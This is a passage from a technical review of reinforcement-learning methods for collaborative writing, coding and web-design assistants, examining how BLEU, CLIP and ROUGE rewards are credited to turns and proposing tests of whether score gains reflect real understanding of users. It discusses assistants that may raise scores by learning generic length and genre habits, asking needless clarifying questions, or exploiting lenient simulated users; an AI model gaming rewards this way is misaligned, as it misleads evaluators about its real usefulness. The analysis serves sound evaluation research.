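Training also made the assistant ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues took the version they had trained on programming with online DPO and gave it questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification of 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. Wu and colleagues describe this as maintaining high accuracy on clear questions, which is generous, because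 the assistant asked for clarification of more than a quarter of them. On macro F1, which balances both kinds of error, the trained model scored 55.1, compared with 53.3 for the untrained model and 56.6 for GPT-4o.

### How much the continuations helped

To test whether looking ahead matters, Wu and colleagues trained writing assistants with six different rewards. Three scored only the immediate reply, one by a judge's rating of its helpfulness, one by its BLEU score, and one by BLEU together with length and interactivity. The other three used continuations of one, two or three turns.

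Wu and colleagues conclude that rewards based on continuations consistently did better and that two turns was a good compromise between benefit and cost. But the choice of reward changed BLEU by at most 0.8 points. All six assistants scored between 36.5 and 37.3, and even the lowest score was 4.3 points above the untrained model's. The assistants differed more in interactivity (0.54 to 0.70) and length (about 1,840 to 2,190 tokens).

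This result is some evidence against the argument from clarifying questions. If rewarding immediate similarity taught assistants to guess, and guessing ruined the article, the assistant trained that way should have had a clearly lower BLEU. One reason it didn't may be that most replies in a writing conversation contain some text that BLEU can score, and few are questions without a draft. The assistant can also learn the usual length and phrasing of Medium articles from immediate scores, without asking the user questions. Programming is a better case for looking ahead, because a program based on a wrong guess usually fails its tests altogether, while an article based on one still shares many words with the target.

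### Which part of the reward moved

The next table gives estimates of how much each term contributed to the total, calculated by putting the published averages for documents into the formula with λ = 0.0001.

| Term | Untrained | Online DPO | Change | PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.322 | 0.368 | +0.046 | 0.385 | +0.063 |
| Token penalty | −0.249 | −0.200 | +0.049 | −0.200 | +0.049 |
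| Judge's rating | 0.460 | 0.920 | +0.460 | 0.780 | +0.320 |
| Total | 0.533 | 1.088 | +0.555 | 0.965 | +0.432 |

With online DPO, the judge's rating accounts for 83% of the gain, shorter output for 9%, and similarity to the hidden article for 8%. With PPO, similarity accounts for 15%. PPO produced the documents closest to their targets, but it is less successful than online DPO by this formula because its interactivity is lower.

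The calculation is approximate. The reported token counts include only the assistant's text, while the penalty covers the user's text as well. The table also uses complete conversations, whereas training scored conversations that ended after two further turns. Neither difference is likely to change the ranking of the terms.

A more serious doubt is whether Wu and colleagues trained with these weights. GPT-4o wrote the chosen and rejected replies, but their average rewards in the appendix, 0.312 and 0.246, are well below the 0.533 that the formula gives the untrained Llama model. Unfinished documents could explain part of the shortfall. The standard deviations are also small, at 0.104 and 0.113. If one of the three continuations moved up one level on the judge's scale, the average over the three would rise by 0.17, so the rewards should vary more than they do unless the judge gave nearly every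 conversation the same rating. The simplest explanation is that the judge's rating had a lower weight when Wu and colleagues generated these data.

The code in verl's recipe, which CollabLLM's first author helped write, instead supports the published formula, since it uses the same weights for documents. But the recipe is a later reimplementation that trains with GRPO, and its settings don't always match the paper's. For mathematics, it subtracts 0.0001 per token, while the paper subtracts 0.0005. So the recipe doesn't show conclusively which weights produced the appendix's averages.

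The conclusion doesn't depend much on the answer. The judge's rating would still account for half of online DPO's gain if its weight were only 0.21, and the weight would have to fall to 0.1 before BLEU contributed as much as the rating. The assistant's habit of asking questions is therefore weak evidence that rewarding closeness to a hidden target leads assistants to ask them, because a judge that rewards questions could have produced the same habit without any target.

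### Dividing the final score among the turns

Wang and colleagues (March 2026) removed the interactivity judge from the reward and trained their writing assistants on BLEU and a small length penalty. They didn't simulate continuations for each reply, so they needed another way to work out which turns had contributed to the score.

The simplest solution is to give every turn the score of the whole conversation. If a conversation ends with a BLEU of 0.45, a useful question in the second turn and a muddled draft in the third both get 0.45. Muddled drafts will score lower on average, but it takes many conversations for the difference to show.

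Wang and colleagues' method, ITPO (implicit turn-wise policy optimization), trains a second language model to divide the score. The model starts as a copy of the assistant. For each token that the assistant wrote, the program compares the probability under this second model, π_φ, with the probability under a fixed reference model, π_ref. The evidence for turn k is the sum over its tokens:

E_k = β × Σₜ log( π_φ(token t) / π_ref(token t) )

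Nobody labels the turns. Training only adjusts π_φ so that the sum of the evidence over all turns, E, predicts the final score R, by minimising

L = −[ R log σ(E) + (1 − R) log(1 − σ(E)) ]

The loss is lowest when σ(E) = R. E should therefore be log(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20 for a conversation with a BLEU of 0.45, and −1.10 for one with a BLEU of 0.25. Training thus makes replies typical of high-scoring conversations more probable under π_φ and raises their evidence.

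A single conversation doesn't determine how its total score should be divided among the turns. A total of −0.20 could come from two turns with −0.10 each, or from one with +0.30 and one with −0.50. The model can learn the right division only because similar replies recur in other conversations with other outcomes. An earlier method, PRIME, uses the evidence for each token as a separate reward. Wang and colleagues found that these token rewards fluctuated during training, even for function words such as "with" and "please", while the sums for whole turns settled quickly.

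The total presents a further difficulty. Conversations with higher scores did get higher totals, but the scale of the totals kept shifting as π_φ changed. The normalised version of the method, Norm-ITPO, therefore uses the evidence only to decide each turn's share of the actual score:

w_k = exp(E_k/η) / Σⱼ exp(E_j/η)

reward for turn k = w_k × R

The shares add up to 1, so the turn rewards add up to R. The constant η, which is 0.4 for documents, controls how unequal the shares are. When η is close to zero, one turn gets nearly all of R, and when η is large, the shares are nearly equal.

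Suppose a conversation with three turns ends with a BLEU of 0.45, and the evidence for the turns is 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Dividing by η = 0.4 gives 1, 0 and −1, and a softmax turns these into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying each share by the BLEU gives the turns rewards of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.04.

No turn can get a negative reward, so a reply that made the article worse still gets something. What counts in training is the comparison with other conversations. Wang and colleagues have the assistant hold eight conversations for each opening request. Under RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out), the training signal for turn k of one conversation is its reward minus the average reward for turn k in the others:

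A_k = r_k − (average of r_k in the other seven)

This comparison is fair on the first turn because all eight replies answer the same request. By the third turn the conversations have diverged, so a reply that revises a good draft is compared with one that revises a bad draft. CollabLLM avoids this problem by comparing replies to the same history.

Splitting a fixed total among turns also puts long conversations at a disadvantage. With equal shares, a BLEU of 0.45 gives each turn 0.15 in a three-turn conversation but 0.09 in a five-turn one. If an opening question adds two turns without raising the score enough, it will receive a smaller reward than an immediate draft.

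### Results with turn rewards

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model less than half the size of CollabLLM's, and updated all its weights. CollabLLM's training changed only a small set of added weights. The results for documents under RLOO were:

| How the score reaches the turns | BLEU | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.0 | 2,400 |
| Every turn gets the whole score | 37.4 | 420 |
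| Random shares, equal on average | 37.8 | 860 |
| PRIME, token by token | 41.0 | 740 |
| A language model assigns the shares | 42.3 | 1,040 |
| ITPO | 44.6 | 1,080 |
| Norm-ITPO | 44.8 | 1,040 |

Most of the improvement, 12.4 of 19.9 points, came from training on the undivided score. Norm-ITPO added the other 7.5. Dividing the score at random brought almost no benefit, so dividing it helps only if the division is informed. Qwen2.5-14B, the language model that assigned shares, could read the target document as well as the conversation, but it did worse than the model that had learned from scores alone.

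The ranking depends on the training procedure. With GRPO instead of RLOO, Norm-ITPO reached 42.8, barely ahead of the language model's shares at 42.5 and behind plain ITPO at 44.6. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that Norm-ITPO outperforms ITPO across the settings. Norm-ITPO had its best document result with PPO and a separate model that estimates future rewards, reaching 45.2 compared with 42.5 for plain ITPO. This supports their argument that a stable scale matters most when another model has to learn to predict the rewards.

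Some of ITPO's lead may come from learning to write enough, because BLEU penalises short documents. The assistants trained with either version of ITPO wrote about 1,000 tokens per conversation, while those that got the whole score at every turn wrote only 420 with RLOO and 360 with GRPO. Length can't be the only reason for the lead, because the assistant that got random shares of the score wrote 860 tokens and gained almost nothing over the one that wrote 420.

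The size of the length penalty affects this comparison, and it is unclear. Wang and colleagues give it as 0.000005 per token, but the combined scores in their results imply 0.00005. The untrained model has a BLEU of 25.0 and a combined score of 12.9, a difference of about 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale for 2,400 tokens. With the larger penalty, Norm-ITPO's combined score under GRPO is 37.9, hardly better than the 37.3 from the undivided score. With the smaller one, the figures would be 42.3 and 39.2. Someone deciding whether the second model is worth the trouble would want to know which penalty was used to train the assistants.

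Under either penalty, similarity accounts for much more of the reward than it does in CollabLLM. With the larger penalty, training with Norm-ITPO and RLOO raises the model's combined score by 26.7 points, and BLEU accounts for 19.9 of those points, or three-quarters. With the smaller penalty, BLEU accounts for 97% of the increase. BLEU also rose by far more than the 6.3 points that PPO achieved in CollabLLM. Removing the interactivity term may be one reason, since the assistant could no longer earn most of its reward by being engaging. But Wang and colleagues also started with a weaker model, updated all its weights and used a different simulated user, and they didn't train an assistant with CollabLLM's continuations for comparison.

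A BLEU of 45 is surprisingly high for this task, in which even the simulated user has only a summary of the article. In the earlier bakery example, a sentence needed seven of the target's nine words, nearly all in place, to reach 43. One possible cause is the common mistake of passing NLTK's BLEU function plain text instead of a list of words, which makes it count single characters. Almost any two English texts share most short runs of characters, so scores rise and the lengths of the texts matter even more. Scoring each target against an unrelated article would show whether this had happened.

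### Do the turn rewards pick out the right turns?

Wang and colleagues checked their second model in two ways. They first compared its total for each conversation with the actual score. Among conversations that began with the same request, the totals and the scores gave fairly similar rankings, with a Kendall correlation of 0.5 to 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This confirms that the model can tell good conversations from bad ones, but not that it divides the score correctly within a conversation.

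Three human experts read 32 conversations and agreed on the best and worst turn in each. Norm-ITPO's rewards matched 48 of these 64 choices, and plain ITPO's matched 47. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model, matched 58, and random choice would match about 16.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however. The paper prints four of the 32 conversations and leaves the other 28 to its supplement. All four come from one request, for an article about a partnership between two cryptocurrency projects, Multichain and Singular. In three of them, the experts named the first reply as the worst, as expected, since the assistant knew least at that point. A rule that always picked the first turn would have matched the experts in those three, so a baseline that accounts for turn position would have been more informative.

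The printed examples also omit the case that makes credit assignment hard, in which the assistant starts by asking a question. In all four, it answers the opening request with a draft or an outline. One draft describes Singular as a programme for digital identity, but the target article describes it as a yield farming protocol, a service that pays returns on cryptocurrency deposits. The user corrects this two turns later. The experts rightly marked the draft down, and asking what Singular does would have avoided the error. But the examples don't show whether the second model would have rewarded that question, because no assistant in them asked it. The closest evidence comes from a mathematics conversation, where the model consistently gave its highest reward to an opening reply that cleared up an ambiguity.

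## Training a web design assistant on the score

When a writing assistant asks a question, the scoring program has no document to compare with the target. This hardly matters in ColBench's design task, because the assistant sends a complete web page in every round. But it is still hard to tell which rounds helped, because a draft that looks nothing like the target may prompt the comment that the assistant needs to get all the later drafts right.

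### One design conversation

In each round, the assistant writes the whole page in HTML, and the simulated user describes how a picture of it differs from the hidden page. The conversation lasts at most ten rounds. The reward for the whole conversation is the CLIP similarity between the final version and the hidden page, a number between 0 and 1.

Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-72B, a large model that can process images, to simulate the user. They warn that a smaller version of this model may give different results. The assistant they trained, Llama-3.1-8B, processes only text, so it can't view the rendered page. If a heading covers the photograph, the assistant gets this information only when the simulated user mentions it, and then has to find the cause in the code.

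A program could score every draft and give each round the change in similarity that it brought:

rₖ = S(yₖ, y*) − S(yₖ₋₁, y*)

Here yₖ is the draft in round k and y* is the hidden page. The first draft earns its full score, and each later draft earns the change from the previous score. Drafts that score 0.64, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.78 would earn 0.64, 0.11, −0.02 and 0.05, which add up to the final 0.78. But if the third draft scored lower because the assistant tried a dark header, and the user replied that the header should be green, the third round would lose reward for a draft that led the user to reveal the right colour.

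Some systems reward single steps. According to *WebCoder* (2026), WebGen-Agent does this using scores from screenshots and from an AI agent that operates the page. Zhou and colleagues' method, SWEET-RL, trains a second model, called a *critic*, to estimate how much each reply contributed to the final score.

### How SWEET-RL works

SWEET-RL learns from recorded conversations. The command that Zhou and colleagues published for the design task runs the untrained Llama model six times on each of 1,000 tasks, producing 6,000 conversations. A program then ranks the attempts at each task by final score, which gives up to 15 pairs per task of a better and a worse conversation about the same hidden page.

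The critic learns from these pairs. It reads the conversation so far, h, the assistant's next reply, m, and the hidden page, c, and outputs a value A(h, m, c) for that reply. Training minimises

L = −log σ( β × [ Σ A(h⁺, m⁺, c) − Σ A(h⁻, m⁻, c) ] )

The plus sign marks the better conversation and the minus sign the worse one. Each sum runs over all the assistant's replies in that conversation, and β and σ have the same roles as in the DPO loss. The loss is lower when the better conversation has the higher total.

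Suppose one attempt at the bakery page ended at 0.85 and another at 0.70. If the critic's values add up to 1.1 for the first and 0 for the second, the loss with β = 1 is 0.29. Equal totals would give 0.69, and swapping the totals would give 1.39. The loss depends on which attempt scored higher but not by how much, so it would be the same if the attempts had ended at 0.85 and 0.84. This is a weakness when the order comes from CLIP, since a customer may not notice any difference between pages whose scores are 0.01 apart.

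In ColBench's programming task, the critic is a language model, and the value of a reply comes from the probabilities of its tokens:

A(h, m, c) = (1/n) × Σₜ log( π_θ(token t) / π_ref(token t) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply, π_θ is the critic and π_ref is a fixed copy of the critic from before training. Both take the hidden program as input. Wang and colleagues later used a similar sum to divide up the BLEU score, but their second model isn't given the target. The critic for the design task must process screenshots, so it is a vision-language model with a *regression head*, an added layer that outputs a single number.

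In the last stage, the assistant writes several alternative replies to the same conversation, and the critic ranks them. Each training pair consists of a chosen reply from the upper half of the ranking and a rejected reply from the lower half. The assistant then learns from these pairs with DPO, as in CollabLLM. The hidden page affects the ranking, but the assistant's probabilities depend only on the conversation. After training, the assistant can work without the critic and for users who have no finished page.

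The main comparison method, multi-turn DPO, trains on pairs of better and worse conversations without a critic. It makes every reply in the better conversation, including any bad drafts, more probable relative to the replies in the worse one. SWEET-RL's critic can rate those drafts separately. SWEET-RL also needs much less computation per reply than CollabLLM, which simulates up to 12 further messages to score one candidate. But the critic's mistakes directly affect the assistant's training.

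### Why the critic may see what the assistant can't

Giving the target to the critic looks like cheating, but there is a mathematical argument for it. Critics usually serve as a baseline. The critic predicts the final score, and training uses the difference between the actual score R and the prediction V:

A = R − V(h, c)

If a conversation ends at 0.80 where the critic expected 0.70, its replies become more probable. The prediction is the same number whichever reply the assistant picks next, so on average it can't favour one reply over another:

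Σₘ π(m|h) × V(h, c) × ∇log π(m|h) = V(h, c) × ∇ Σₘ π(m|h) = V(h, c) × ∇1 = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the assistant's internal numbers raises a quantity fastest. The probabilities of all possible replies always add to 1, so no change can raise their sum, and the term is zero. A better prediction then reduces the noise in training without changing what the assistant is trained to do.

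According to Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison's *Le Critique* (2026), this requires that the critic's extra information be independent of the reply it is helping to judge, given the conversation so far. A fixed hidden page meets this condition, but the user's comment on the draft being judged does not. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) showed that well-chosen partial information can work as well as all the hidden information, or better. A list of the hidden page's colours and positions might therefore serve a design critic as well as a screenshot.

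The benefit can be large in tasks with many turns. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a model to solve Sudoku puzzles by filling in one cell per turn. Training with an ordinary critic worked less well than comparing each attempt with the group's average. A critic that saw the solved grid did better than both, and the gain was the largest in any of their tasks. They explain that without the solution, judging a move in a half-filled grid means solving most of the puzzle. Judging web pages without the target would be even harder, because a critic could not work out from the request that the owner wants a cream background, however much it reasoned.

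The assistant could also overfit. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, gave a critic the reference answers to 1,460 mathematics problems. The model trained with this critic improved faster at first, but its accuracy on unseen problems peaked earlier and then declined. SWEET-RL's 1,000 design tasks are a similarly small set, although its gains carried over to new pages from the same collection.

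These results don't fully apply to SWEET-RL because many different pages could satisfy a request for a bakery page, whereas a Sudoku puzzle determines its solution. SWEET-RL also uses the critic to rank replies instead of subtracting the critic's prediction from the actual score, and a ranking doesn't record how much better one reply is than another.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the hidden page is equally likely to be cream or dark. A cream draft leads to a final score of 0.90 if the guess is right and 0.60 if it is wrong, an average of 0.75. A draft that shows both colours, so that the user names the right one, leads to 0.80 either way. A critic that can't see the hidden page would always rank the two-colour draft higher. A critic that sees the page ranks the cream draft higher whenever the target is cream, which is half the time. The assistant learns only from which draft ranks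 higher, so the opposite rankings cancel out and training doesn't favour the two-colour draft.

Ten rounds usually leave time to correct a wrong colour, so the real loss is probably smaller. It would be largest for details the user is slow to mention. Weighting each pair by the difference in the critic's values would reduce the problem, because the 0.20 the cautious draft gains when the guess is wrong outweighs the 0.10 it loses when the guess is right.

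### The scores

The table gives Zhou and colleagues' results on the design task. The cosine is the average CLIP similarity times 100. The win rate is the share of tasks in which the assistant's final page is closer to the hidden page than GPT-4o's is, also measured by CLIP similarity.

| Assistant | Cosine | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single turn | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with interaction | 72.4 | 33.8% |
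| Llama-3.1-8B, multi-turn DPO | 76.9 | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL | 77.7 | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o, with interaction | 78.1 | 50% by definition |

These figures date from March 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced both Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. Newer results for the design task are hard to find. *InfoPO* (2026), a method for training assistants to consult users, uses ColBench but omits the design half because comparing pages requires a model that can process images. So it is unclear how much a current model could gain from training on this task.

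Most of the improvement came from letting the model show drafts and read the user's comments, which raised the untrained model's score by 9.3 points. DPO added 4.5 points and SWEET-RL another 0.8. Pages made without any feedback already score above 60, so a better measure is how much of the remaining 36.9 points to a perfect match each method closed. Interaction alone closed 25% of that gap, DPO brought this to 37%, and SWEET-RL to 40%. GPT-4o reached 41%.

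SWEET-RL's lead over DPO looks much bigger in win rate (5.4 points) than in average cosine score (0.8 points). A page that beats GPT-4o's by 0.001 counts as much toward the win rate as one that beats it by 0.2. If the differences between an assistant's scores and GPT-4o's follow a bell curve, the published averages and win rates imply a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 9 cosine points for the two trained assistants. With a standard deviation of 8 points and two nearly equal assistants, one extra cosine point adds about 5 points of win rate. A lead of 0.8 should then appear as about 4, so the win-rate gap mostly reflects the same small lead on a more sensitive scale.

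Chance could also account for some of the 5.4-point gap. Over 500 test tasks, the gap amounts to 27 wins, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the two win rates were independent, the gap would be 1.7 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of 2. But both assistants worked on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could be more conclusive. If their outcomes differed on only 100 tasks, a lead of 27 wins would be 2.7 standard errors.

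*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a study needs about 194 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, and 783 for 55%. With 500 tasks, the smallest win rate detectable with that chance is about 56%. DPO's 42.8% is therefore clearly below GPT-4o, while SWEET-RL's 48.2% can't be distinguished from a tie. Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that their method lets Llama "match or exceed" GPT-4o. For web design, "match" is reasonable, but the averages don't support "exceed".

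Llama-3.1-70B, working in a single turn without feedback, scored 61.8, no better than the 63.1 of the model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model is surely better at programming, but that doesn't help it guess a page that the request barely describes. It may even have written more elaborate pages, which would look less like the simple ones in WebSight. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if the single-turn score measured skill at web design, a model about nine times as large should have scored clearly higher.

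### Do the ablations carry over?

Zhou and colleagues ran their ablations on the programming task, removing one part of the method at a time to find out how much it contributed. The success rate fell when they withheld the hidden program from the critic, when they replaced the token probabilities with a regression head, and when they stopped averaging over the length of the reply.

The first finding probably holds for web design too, because the request says so little about the page that a critic without the target could hardly tell a good draft from a bad one. But the programming critic reads the reference's exact code, while the design critic has to interpret a picture and may misread it, so how much the target helps could differ considerably between the two.

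The second finding is awkward for the design task, which uses the regression head that did worse in programming. Zhou and colleagues argue that token probabilities suit what a language model has already learned, whereas a new output layer must be trained from scratch and generalises poorly. If the same holds for images, a better critic might widen SWEET-RL's small lead in web design. The lead could also be small for another reason, such as CLIP's failure to register the fine corrections that a good critic would favour. An ablation on the design task could separate these explanations. The third finding has no direct counterpart in the design task, since a regression head gives one number per reply and has no token values to average.

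Anyone who wants to run the missing ablations has to write some of the training code first. The released example training script covers only programming. It trains the critic for four passes over the data and the assistant for one, and draws four random pairs from each ranking. For web design, the release includes commands for generating conversations and testing an assistant, but no script for training the vision critic.

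### A rough page first

A good strategy for the design task is probably to send a rough page early, correct the large features over the next rounds and leave the fine edits for last. Only the last page counts, so a crude first draft doesn't lower the reward. The simulated user responds to pictures but ignores questions, so the assistant learns nothing about the target until it shows a page. Large features such as the background also affect the CLIP score most, so they are worth settling while there are rounds left to fix mistakes.

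Fine edits near the end are a gamble, because the assistant rewrites the whole page each time and can break a part that was right. Suppose a small correction raises the score by 0.01 and a broken layout lowers it by 0.10. Another round pays only if

(1 − p) × 0.01 > p × 0.10

where p is the probability of breaking something. This holds when p is below about 9%. A careful assistant should therefore change very little in the last rounds, or stop. It could also go back to an earlier draft, which is still in the conversation, if the user's complaints have grown worse. The rule that Li and colleagues used in ReLook, discarding revisions that don't raise the score, enforces the same caution.

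A human designer might sensibly work the same way, since customers often find it easier to react to a sketch than to describe a page. But the reward doesn't account for the customer's time. An assistant that reaches 0.80 in nine rounds gets a higher reward than one that reaches 0.79 in two, though few bakery owners would prefer the slower one.

Rewarding the assistant based on checks along the way encourages different habits. In one task from *WebCoder*, the assistant changes an existing website in five rounds, and a simulated user has to accept each change before the next one begins. The user rejected the first attempt at the third change, then accepted the second after the assistant rearranged that part of the page. The final site got full marks on all 27 items of a checklist. In such a system, the assistant can't leave a rough attempt to fix later, but it also can't use one to explore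 what the user might like.

Checklists need a judge, and judges of web pages can be unreliable. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) tested language models that grade pages from screenshots and code, using 671 tasks and eight page-writing models. The judges' rankings of the eight models agreed well with human rankings, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.91, but on individual pairs of pages the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. The comparisons probably allowed ties, which would put chance agreement below 50%. Even so, the judge that ranked the models best was the worst at judging individual pairs. SWEET-RL depends on judging such pairs, since each training example for the critic starts from two attempts at the same page.

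## Testing whether a higher score means the user was understood

An assistant's similarity score can rise because it has understood the particular user, or because it has learned what Medium articles or WebSight pages are usually like. The published averages combine both effects, but an evaluator can separate them with eight tests. The first measures the assistant's score when it never hears from the user, and the last uses human readers.

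### The no-interaction baseline

The first test measures how well an assistant can score from the opening request alone, to show how much the user's replies contribute. If most of the gain from training remains without those replies, the evaluator should worry. The baseline assistant must have trained on the same score as the assistant under test. Otherwise, the evaluator would attribute to the conversation gains that came from what training teaches about length and genre. ColBench's single-turn scores can't serve as this baseline because they come from untrained models.

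Zeng and colleagues have such a baseline by accident. One of their comparison assistants, trained on ROUGE-L with ordinary GRPO, submitted its first draft in every test conversation, although its prompt required it to ask clarifying questions first. The untrained model did the same. Training probably included few conversations in which the assistant asked a question, and GRPO can't reinforce a behaviour that is absent from every attempt in a group.

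Their own method, CToM (Collaborative Theory of Mind), has the assistant predict the user's reply to a draft before the user sees it:

1. In each round the assistant writes a short plan and decides whether to ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft shown.
2. If it writes a draft, it also writes the reply it expects, in the user's voice.
3. A fixed set of rules classifies the expected reply as satisfied or dissatisfied by its wording. If it is dissatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, and shows the user only the last version.
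4. During training, the simulated user also replies to the drafts that the assistant discarded. All these replies serve as model answers for the predictions.

The training loss for the predictions is

L_pred = −average of (1/|u|) × log π(u | conversation, draft)

where u is the simulated user's actual reply, |u| is its length in tokens and π is the probability that the assistant gives to it. Training minimises this loss together with the GRPO loss, which depends on ROUGE-L and the small penalty for the user's effort. A cap keeps the influence of the predictions to at most half that of GRPO.

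| Assistant | ROUGE-L | Standard error | User replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.69 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 17.92 | 0.29 | 0 |
| CToM without prediction loss or effort penalty | 18.07 | 0.35 | 4.8 |
| CToM without effort penalty | 19.18 | 0.40 | 5.0 |
| CToM | 19.08 | 0.51 | 3.9 |

CToM gained 5.39 points over the untrained model, and ordinary GRPO gained 4.23. Roughly four-fifths of CToM's gain was therefore available without any reply from the user. The remaining 1.16 points are about twice their standard error if the two estimates are independent.

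The third row is more troubling because that assistant heard from the user nearly five times per conversation but scored only 0.15 points more than the one that never did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clearer gains appear only with the prediction loss. But training with that loss teaches the assistant what simulated users in the training tasks tend to complain about, so even these gains may partly reflect knowledge of typical users rather than of the user in the conversation.

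This inference has limits. Unlike the other two, the CToM assistants were prompted to plan, predict and revise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replies. The opening request also contains some information about the target, and ordinary GRPO may have taught the assistant to use it better, which would count as understanding the user. Finally, two assistants can reach similar scores in different ways, so the four-fifths figure doesn't break down CToM's own gain.

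Length could explain much of ordinary GRPO's gain, since the assistant's output grew from 259 to 353 tokens. If the hidden article has 1,000 tokens and the share of the draft that matches it in order stays the same, ROUGE-L grows in proportion to c/(c + 1,000), where c is the draft's length. The longer draft would then score about 17.4. This estimate is a little high, because the matching share usually falls as a draft gets longer. An easy test of the length explanation would be to tell the untrained model to write 353 tokens.

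CToM's simulated user states the target length when asked, so a fairer baseline would include that length in the opening request. If the baseline then scored as well as CToM, the assistant's most valuable question would have been how long the article should be.

Counting the assistant's questions is no substitute for this test. Zeng and colleagues also trained a version of CToM with an extra term that kept its choice of actions varied. On writing tasks, questions rose from 33% to 46% of its actions, while ROUGE-L fell from 19.08 to 18.79, a difference that could be chance.

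### Scoring against other works

The second test scores each final product against another task's target. It isolates what the assistant has learned about articles or pages in general. With N tasks, final products yᵢ and targets yᵢ*, the two averages are

own = (1/N) × Σᵢ S(yᵢ, yᵢ*)

other = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ S(yᵢ, yⱼ*), taken over all pairs with i ≠ j

The gain specific to the user is the rise in the average score against the right article minus the rise in the average score against wrong articles. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training raises the first average from 14 to 19 and the second from 10 to 14. Only one of the five points gained is then specific to the user, which should worry an evaluator more than a low score would.

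This test needs only the saved documents and a few minutes of computing. The wrong target should share the right target's topic, because the opening request already gives the assistant the topic. An article about optimism will resemble another article about optimism more than one about cryptocurrency, even if the assistant learned nothing beyond that request. For example, a bakery's page should be compared with another bakery's page.

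The third test measures the similarity between two good works on the same brief. Two writers each write an article from the same full notes, or two designers each build a page from the same specification. The program then scores one work against the other. Because both works satisfy the brief, this isolates the part of the score that depends on accidental choices of wording or layout.

If this score is barely above the one for a wrong target, the metric can hardly detect that a work satisfies its brief. If the trained assistant scores higher than the second writer, it's probably learning habits of the target's author that the brief never required. With both reference points, an evaluator can put the assistant on a more useful scale:

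(own − other) / (peer − other)

where peer is the score between the two good works. If a wrong article scores 14 and a second writer's article 22, CToM's 19.08 becomes 0.64. Zeng and colleagues publish neither reference point, so the true figure could be very different.

Thirty briefs would be a useful start. The standard error of CToM's score over 117 articles implies that scores for single articles have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If the writers' scores vary as much, their average over thirty briefs would have a standard error of about one point.

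### Changing what the user says

In the fourth test, the trained assistant talks to a simulated user that gives no useful answers, for example by replying "I don't mind, whatever you think is best" to every question and draft. The assistant keeps its prompt, its training and its chance to write several drafts, so the test isolates the effect of the information in the replies. This test avoids the difference in prompts that weakens the comparison between CToM and ordinary GRPO.

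If the score hardly falls when the user is unhelpful, the assistant was getting little from the user. A large fall is harder to interpret, because the assistant may never have encountered such an unhelpful user and may respond badly for that reason, for instance by asking questions until it runs out of rounds. Another useful test is to give the assistant replies meant for a different task. If it uses them, it should produce a document closer to that task's target.

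The fifth test searches for copied phrases. A program finds runs of, say, six or more words that occur in both the final product and the target, and checks whether the user wrote them first. It then removes these runs from both texts and scores the texts again, which separates the effect of dictation from the rest of the score. It would be worrying if the gain in score disappeared, or if the share of copied runs grew during training.

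This check is still needed when the user's replies are short. If a draft has 500 words and the target has 1,000, each additional word in their common subsequence raises ROUGE-L by 2/1,500, or 0.13 points. CToM's lead of 1.16 points over ordinary GRPO would then amount to about nine words, which a few names and set phrases from the user could supply. Such names are a legitimate result of a good question, so the search should look for long runs of words rather than single words.

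The sixth test replaces the simulated user with a different one and isolates habits that only worked with the training partner. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, ran it with Medium articles and a BLEU reward. Their assistant, Gemma-3-4B, practised with Qwen2.5-7B as the user, and the far larger Qwen3-235B played the user in the test:

| Assistant | BLEU | Tokens per conversation |
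|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 2,470 |
| Trained with an ordinary simulated user | 26.1 | 4,000 |
| Trained with a fine-tuned simulated user | 34.6 | 2,270 |

Training with the ordinary simulated user made the assistant worse on the measure that the training rewarded. Wang, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to simulated users that accept poor work or reveal the answer too early. That is plausible, but they don't report how often this happened in the writing conversations, or what BLEU score the assistant reached with the simulated user from training. Without that score, it is hard to tell whether the assistant exploited the simulated user or trained badly.

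The paper presents the fine-tuned user as a copy of real human behaviour. According to its appendix, however, the fine-tuned user learned from conversations in which Qwen3-235B played the user, and Qwen3-235B also played the user in the later test. The third assistant had therefore trained with an imitation of the model used to test it, so its score of 34.6 is weak evidence of how well it would understand real people.

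The same paper gives a formula for how far a score can shift when a real user replaces the simulated one:

gap ≤ R_max × Σᵢ (H − i) × δᵢ, with i running from 0 to H − 1

H is the number of turns and R_max the largest reward possible in one turn. δᵢ measures how differently the two users respond in turn i, as the sum of the differences in probability over all possible messages. If δ is the same in every turn, the limit grows with the square of the number of turns, and Wang, Yuan and colleagues conclude that errors compound quadratically. But this assumes that every turn can earn a reward. With a terminal reward, only the last turn counts, and the same reasoning gives

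gap ≤ R_max × Σᵢ δᵢ

With seven turns and δ = 0.05, the first limit is 1.4, which exceeds BLEU's whole range, and the second is 0.35. Small differences between simulated and real users still add up, but more slowly than the paper suggests.

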